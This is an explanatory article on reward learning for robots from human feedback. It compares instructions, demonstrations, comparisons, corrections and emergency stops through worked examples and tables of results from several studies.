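With a comparison, the robot knows the person's options because it offered them, but with the other channels it usually has to assume what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the robot's estimate of the reward worse.

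### What does the robot need to understand a sentence?

Sentences are the hardest case because the robot must model both what the person might have said and what each sentence means. Jeon and colleagues treat all the paths that fit a sentence as equally likely, so the sentence's reward is the average of those paths' rewards.

One example is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey this by standing still, but someone who wanted that would probably have told it not to move. A pragmatic learner reasons this way, and the formula captures this reasoning if the robot's set of options includes the right alternatives.

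Suppose the robot can stay on the bank, cross by a bridge or wade through the water. It assigns equal probability to the person wanting it across and wanting it to stay. If she wants it across, the bridge is worth 2 and staying is worth 0. If she wants it to stay, these values are reversed. "Do not go into the water" fits both the bridge and staying, so it has an average reward of 1 in both cases. The table shows how likely she is to give this instruction at β = 1.

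| Sentences the robot thinks she could have used | If she wants it across | If she wants it to stay |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" and "Don't move" | 73% | 27% |
| The same two and "Take the bridge" | 24% | 24% |

With two possible sentences, the robot becomes 73% sure that she wants it across. With three, it learns nothing about whether she does, because she had a clearer way to ask for either outcome. What the robot learns from the same words therefore depends on what it thinks she could have said instead.

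Nobody can list every sentence a person might use. The mushroom experiments avoided this problem by using a fixed set of messages. Recent robotics systems instead use a language model to suggest what a sentence means, which is more practical but makes it harder to check which alternatives the model considered.

### Combining a sentence with a demonstration

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a table. It knows it should keep a certain distance from one thing, but not which thing or how far. It considers four things (a laptop, a person, a bowl and a plant) and three distances (10, 20 and 30 cm), which makes 12 hypotheses.

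The user says "Keep away from electronics". Only the laptop is electronic, so three hypotheses remain, one for each distance.

Suppose she demonstrates instead. Her path passes 20 cm from the laptop, 30 cm from the person, 10 cm from the bowl and 20 cm from the plant. If the robot assumes she keeps exactly the distance she wants, only one distance fits each of the four, so four hypotheses remain.

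| Thing to avoid | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Fits the sentence | Fits both | Fits the sentence |
| Person | – | – | Fits the demonstration |
| Bowl | Fits the demonstration | – | – |
| Plant | – | Fits the demonstration | – |

Together, the sentence and the demonstration leave only the hypothesis that the robot should keep 20 cm from the laptop. The robot learns which object matters from the sentence and how far away to stay from the demonstration. If the plant were a phone, the sentence alone would leave six hypotheses and adding the demonstration would reduce them to two, so the robot would need another demonstration or a more specific sentence.

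People make mistakes, so a real robot should weigh hypotheses instead of eliminating them. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the feedback under each reward function. If a sentence or path that suits a hypothesis has a reward of 1 and an unsuitable one has 0, then at β = 3 suitable feedback is about 20 times as likely as unsuitable feedback. The right hypothesis then has a probability of 29% after the sentence alone, 23% after the demonstration alone and 79% after both.

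This also lets the robot handle contradictions. Suppose the user says "Keep away from electronics" but passes 2 cm from the laptop, which fits none of the three distances. Strict elimination would leave no hypotheses. With β = 3 for both channels, the robot gives the laptop a 48% probability and the three hypotheses that fit her path a combined 48%. If it lowers β to 1 for demonstrations, because people often move carelessly, the laptop's probability rises to 81%.

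The result therefore depends on how much weight the robot gives each type of feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that different types may conflict and describes other ways to combine them, such as converting demonstrations into preferences or using each type for a different purpose. *MAVRL* (2026) uses a separate probability model for each type, so designers don't have to balance them by hand.

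Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. That assumption is doubtful if a person forgets about the phone both when she speaks and when she demonstrates, because the robot then counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of channel may also be informative. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a small correction would not have fixed its plan. But people also choose channels because they are easy, as several did when teaching the hotel robot, so a robot could infer too much from the choice.

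### Asking for the most informative feedback

Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask for the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain, meaning the feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely hypotheses. In the coffee example, the robot can expect the following gains.

| Request | Hypotheses left out of 12 | Information gain |
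|---|---|---|
| Say which kind of thing to avoid | 3 | 2 bits |
| Demonstrate the task | 4 | 1.6 bits |
| Choose between two paths | 6 at best | At most 1 bit |

The robot should ask for the sentence first and then the demonstration. If it could only ask for comparisons, it would need at least four, because three answers with two options each can distinguish only eight hypotheses. If the robot considered five distances instead of three, however, it would gain 2.3 bits from a demonstration and should ask for that first. It can also account for the effort each request requires of the person.

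Jeon and colleagues tested this approach on simulated people, using demonstrations and comparisons but not sentences. The robot asked ten questions in small grid worlds, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were more informative at first, but comparisons became more informative once the robot had a rough idea of the reward. Using both led to better behaviour in new grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

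Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern with four types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Five demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than five pieces of any other type. A demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, whereas a comparison covers only two paths.

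With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons came first because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones or two with different starting points. An expert's demonstrations contain only the best paths, so they don't show which of two bad paths is worse.

These rankings count every piece of feedback equally, although giving a demonstration usually takes more effort than choosing between two paths. The simulated teacher also knew the true reward and never made a mistake.

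### When more feedback in the same place doesn't help

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of these types from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the laptop and a phone lie side by side on the table, so that every path passes both at the same distance. The robot can't learn which one matters from any number of demonstrations or comparisons on that table, so it needs feedback from a table where they are apart.

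The researchers therefore designed an algorithm that first chooses informative environments and then chooses feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, and kept ten for the final test. Rewards learned this way led to perfect behaviour on new layouts in one kind of grid and nearly perfect behaviour in the other, whichever type of feedback the teacher gave. Randomly chosen feedback did worse with the same budget.

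However, the algorithm needs the true reward to choose the feedback, so its results show what an expert teacher could achieve. A robot still learning the reward couldn't use the algorithm to decide what to ask.

The best type of feedback also depended on the task. When feedback was chosen at random in a grid with lava, emergency stops were more informative than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, which was the most important thing to avoid, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

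Words could help with the laptop and the phone because a user can name either one wherever they are. But this works only if the robot treats the sentence as information about the reward itself. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, a sentence stands only for the paths that fit it. "Avoid the phone" and "avoid the laptop" fit the same paths on that table, so the robot would learn the same thing from both. Larian and colleagues did not test language, so this advantage is an inference.

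### Do descriptions work best?

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks, such as walking, moving an object with a robot arm and driving on a motorway. They generated all the feedback by computer from expert programs and the true reward.

| Type of feedback | What the learner received |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
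| Comparison | Which of two stretches was better |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a stretch |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups was better |

The two descriptive types of feedback generally produced the best behaviour, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Descriptions also held up better than most types when the researchers added errors.

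The descriptions contained no words, so this result is not clear support for telling. A computer sorted the situations and actions into groups (10,000 in the standard setup) and calculated each group's average true reward. No person could provide these averages, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptive feedback from people would be difficult.

Descriptions probably also had an advantage because each one gave the value of a single moment. A rating covered up to 50 steps, so the learner had to work out which steps were good. Praise such as "good job" has the same drawback. The study therefore suggests that feedback about features is valuable if people can give it accurately, but doesn't show that they can.

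Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the six learned reward functions worked as well as the best single type on one running task, but no better than the typical single type on a walking task. *MAVRL* reports better results from learning jointly from several types. The benefit of adding a type may therefore depend on how the learner combines it with the others.

In the study by Metz and colleagues, rewards learned from demonstrations often correlated weakly with the true reward, but in one task a simulated humanoid trained with them still performed almost as well as the expert.

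### Naming the feature before asking for a demonstration

A robot can also use words to get better demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names the features its teacher seems to have neglected.

The robot uses a separate β for each feature, because a person may carefully keep a mug upright but pay no attention to the laptop. The probability of a path is proportional to:

e^(β₁·w₁·φ₁ + β₂·w₂·φ₂ + …)

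For each feature, φ is its total value along the path, w is its true weight and β is how carefully the person attends to it. If either β or w is 0, the feature drops out of the formula, so a neglected feature looks the same as an unimportant one.

In simulations, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then up to five more. It generally learned the reward faster when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones.

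The researchers then tested the approach with 12 people and a real robot arm. The participants knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and people. They moved the arm by hand to give new demonstrations under three conditions. The table shows how the quality of the learned behaviour changed, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best).

| What the robot did before asking | Change in learned behaviour | Perceived workload |
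|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

The robot improved only when it named the feature, and the advantage of this condition over the other two was statistically significant (p < .001). But most of this advantage came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about the laptop. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations made the behaviour worse (−0.017). With the same kind of weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences could be due to chance (p ≥ .18).

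The explanation affected what people demonstrated. They mostly reported concentrating on the named feature and were less consistent about the others. A robot that doesn't account for this change may treat the other features as irrelevant. By contrast, after watching the robot's current behaviour, people often misjudged which feature it was having trouble with.

Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour and two preferred no guidance. The differences in workload could be due to chance. The robot always named the correct feature in this experiment, so the results don't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

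*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a way to spare people the extra demonstrations. The robot identifies the neglected feature in the same way but then offers a choice between two paths that differ in that feature, such as one close to a person and one further away. This combines the information that demonstrations provide early on with the ease of answering a comparison.

People seem to like questions about features. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes research in which people thought a robot was smartest when it asked about specific features, such as "Should I keep this orientation at the start?". Feature questions were also the most common type when people learned from one another (82%). However, a question that makes a robot seem smart isn't necessarily the most informative one.

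### Words for the features, demonstrations for the weights

In the coffee example, a sentence and a demonstration each taught part of the task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system designed to split teaching this way. Typed corrections change which features the robot considers, and demonstrations determine how much weight each feature gets.

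Suppose the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model edits the robot's list of features in three steps:

1. It adds the distance to the laptop if no existing feature covers the correction, and writes the computer code to measure it.
2. It generalizes the feature to other electronics, because it infers that the user wants to prevent damage to them.
3. It removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

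The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler systems in a simulated grid world. All of them received the same corrections and learned the weights from simulated expert demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour.

| System | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Feature irrelevant | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
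| Only removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the whole list at once | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

FLEX did well on every problem, but the researchers had designed the problems around its three steps. Every system used language, so the comparison shows which way of using a correction works best, but not whether a sentence identifies features better than extra demonstrations would.

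In another experiment, researchers told 12 people which preference to teach a robot, showed them the robot's path next to a better one, and had them type corrections. The participants rated FLEX higher than the system that only adds features, both for task performance (p = .035) and for understanding what they meant (p = .006). The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations that experts had given on a real robot arm, so the participants didn't have to demonstrate anything. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

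FLEX ignores information about amounts. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the system learns that the distance matters but relies on the demonstrations to learn whether it should increase. This seems reasonable for fine trade-offs, which people can find hard to put into words, but a better system would keep the information in "even further".

Hwang and colleagues also use a sentence to narrow down what a demonstration means. Their language model uses both to mark which parts of the scene are irrelevant. During training, the system penalizes the learned reward function if it responds to those parts. The demonstration can also clarify the sentence. If the user says only "Stay away" and demonstrates a path that curves around the laptop, the language model can infer that she wants the robot to avoid the laptop.

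### Do the findings about people carry over?

Most of this work simulates the people who give the feedback. Two of the studies also recruited participants, but only 12 each.

| Study | Feedback | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Demonstrations and comparisons | Simulated people |
| Metz and colleagues | Six types, none in words | Simulated people |
| Larian and colleagues | Four types, none in words | A simulated expert |
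| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Demonstrations after a question in words | Simulated people, then 12 real ones |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Typed corrections and demonstrations | Simulated experts, then 12 people for the corrections and real experts for the demonstrations |

None of these studies compared robots given only sentences with robots given only demonstrations from the same people, as the collecting games did with human learners. Any conclusion about whether telling has the same advantage with robots therefore rests partly on inference.

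In the collecting games, telling helped more as the rules became more complex. This advantage may be smaller for machines, because a robot can store every demonstration exactly, while a person has to remember a few seconds of movement. But memory doesn't help if the demonstrations fit several rewards. For example, a robot that has only seen the laptop and phone side by side can't tell apart their effects on the reward.

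The finding that showing works without shared features is less reassuring for robots. In the games, the learner could see colours and shapes that the teacher couldn't. With a robot, the learner is often the one missing a feature. A robot with no measure of distance to electronics can't use the instruction "Keep away from electronics". A demonstration may fail less obviously, because the robot will try to fit the path using the features it has. It might learn to move closer to the plant when the user was only avoiding the laptop.

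A robot can sometimes detect this problem. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people demonstrated how to avoid something that the robot had a feature for in some cases but not in others. The robot estimated β along with the reward. When it had the right feature, as with the laptop, it could explain the demonstrations well and inferred a high β. A low β for every candidate reward suggests that the demonstrator was careless or that a feature is missing. The robot could then ask the user in words what she was avoiding.

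A language model may let the robot add the missing feature, but it can also infer too much from a sentence. For example, a user who wants to protect her laptop may not mind if the robot passes close to an old calculator. FLEX relies on common sense to generalize from one object to others, and its designers acknowledge that this fails for personal or unusual preferences. A demonstration near the calculator would reveal the mistake, so demonstrations can also be used to check how the robot has interpreted an instruction.

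### What to ask for in different situations

The table combines the results for machines with the findings about human learners. The simulations mostly count pieces of feedback, not the time and effort people spend giving them, so a request that is quicker or easier to answer may be better in practice even if it is less informative.

| Situation | What the robot should ask for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
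| It knows little about the reward and can't use language | Demonstrations | Tested in simulation |
| It has a rough idea of the reward and needs to refine it | Comparisons | Tested in simulation |
| One severe hazard matters most | Emergency stops, in preference to random comparisons | Tested in one simulated grid world |
| Earlier demonstrations may have neglected a feature | A demonstration that addresses the feature, which the robot names | Tested with 12 people; most of the gain came from the weighting |
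| It has only seen two features together | Feedback in a place where they differ | Tested in simulation |
| It can't go to such a place | A sentence that names the feature | Inferred |
| It doesn't know which features matter | A sentence | Inferred from experiments with human learners |
| It knows the features but not the exact trade-offs | Demonstrations or comparisons | Inferred from people sorting discs and choosing flights |
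| A language model may have generalized too far | A demonstration with one of the other objects it included | Inferred |
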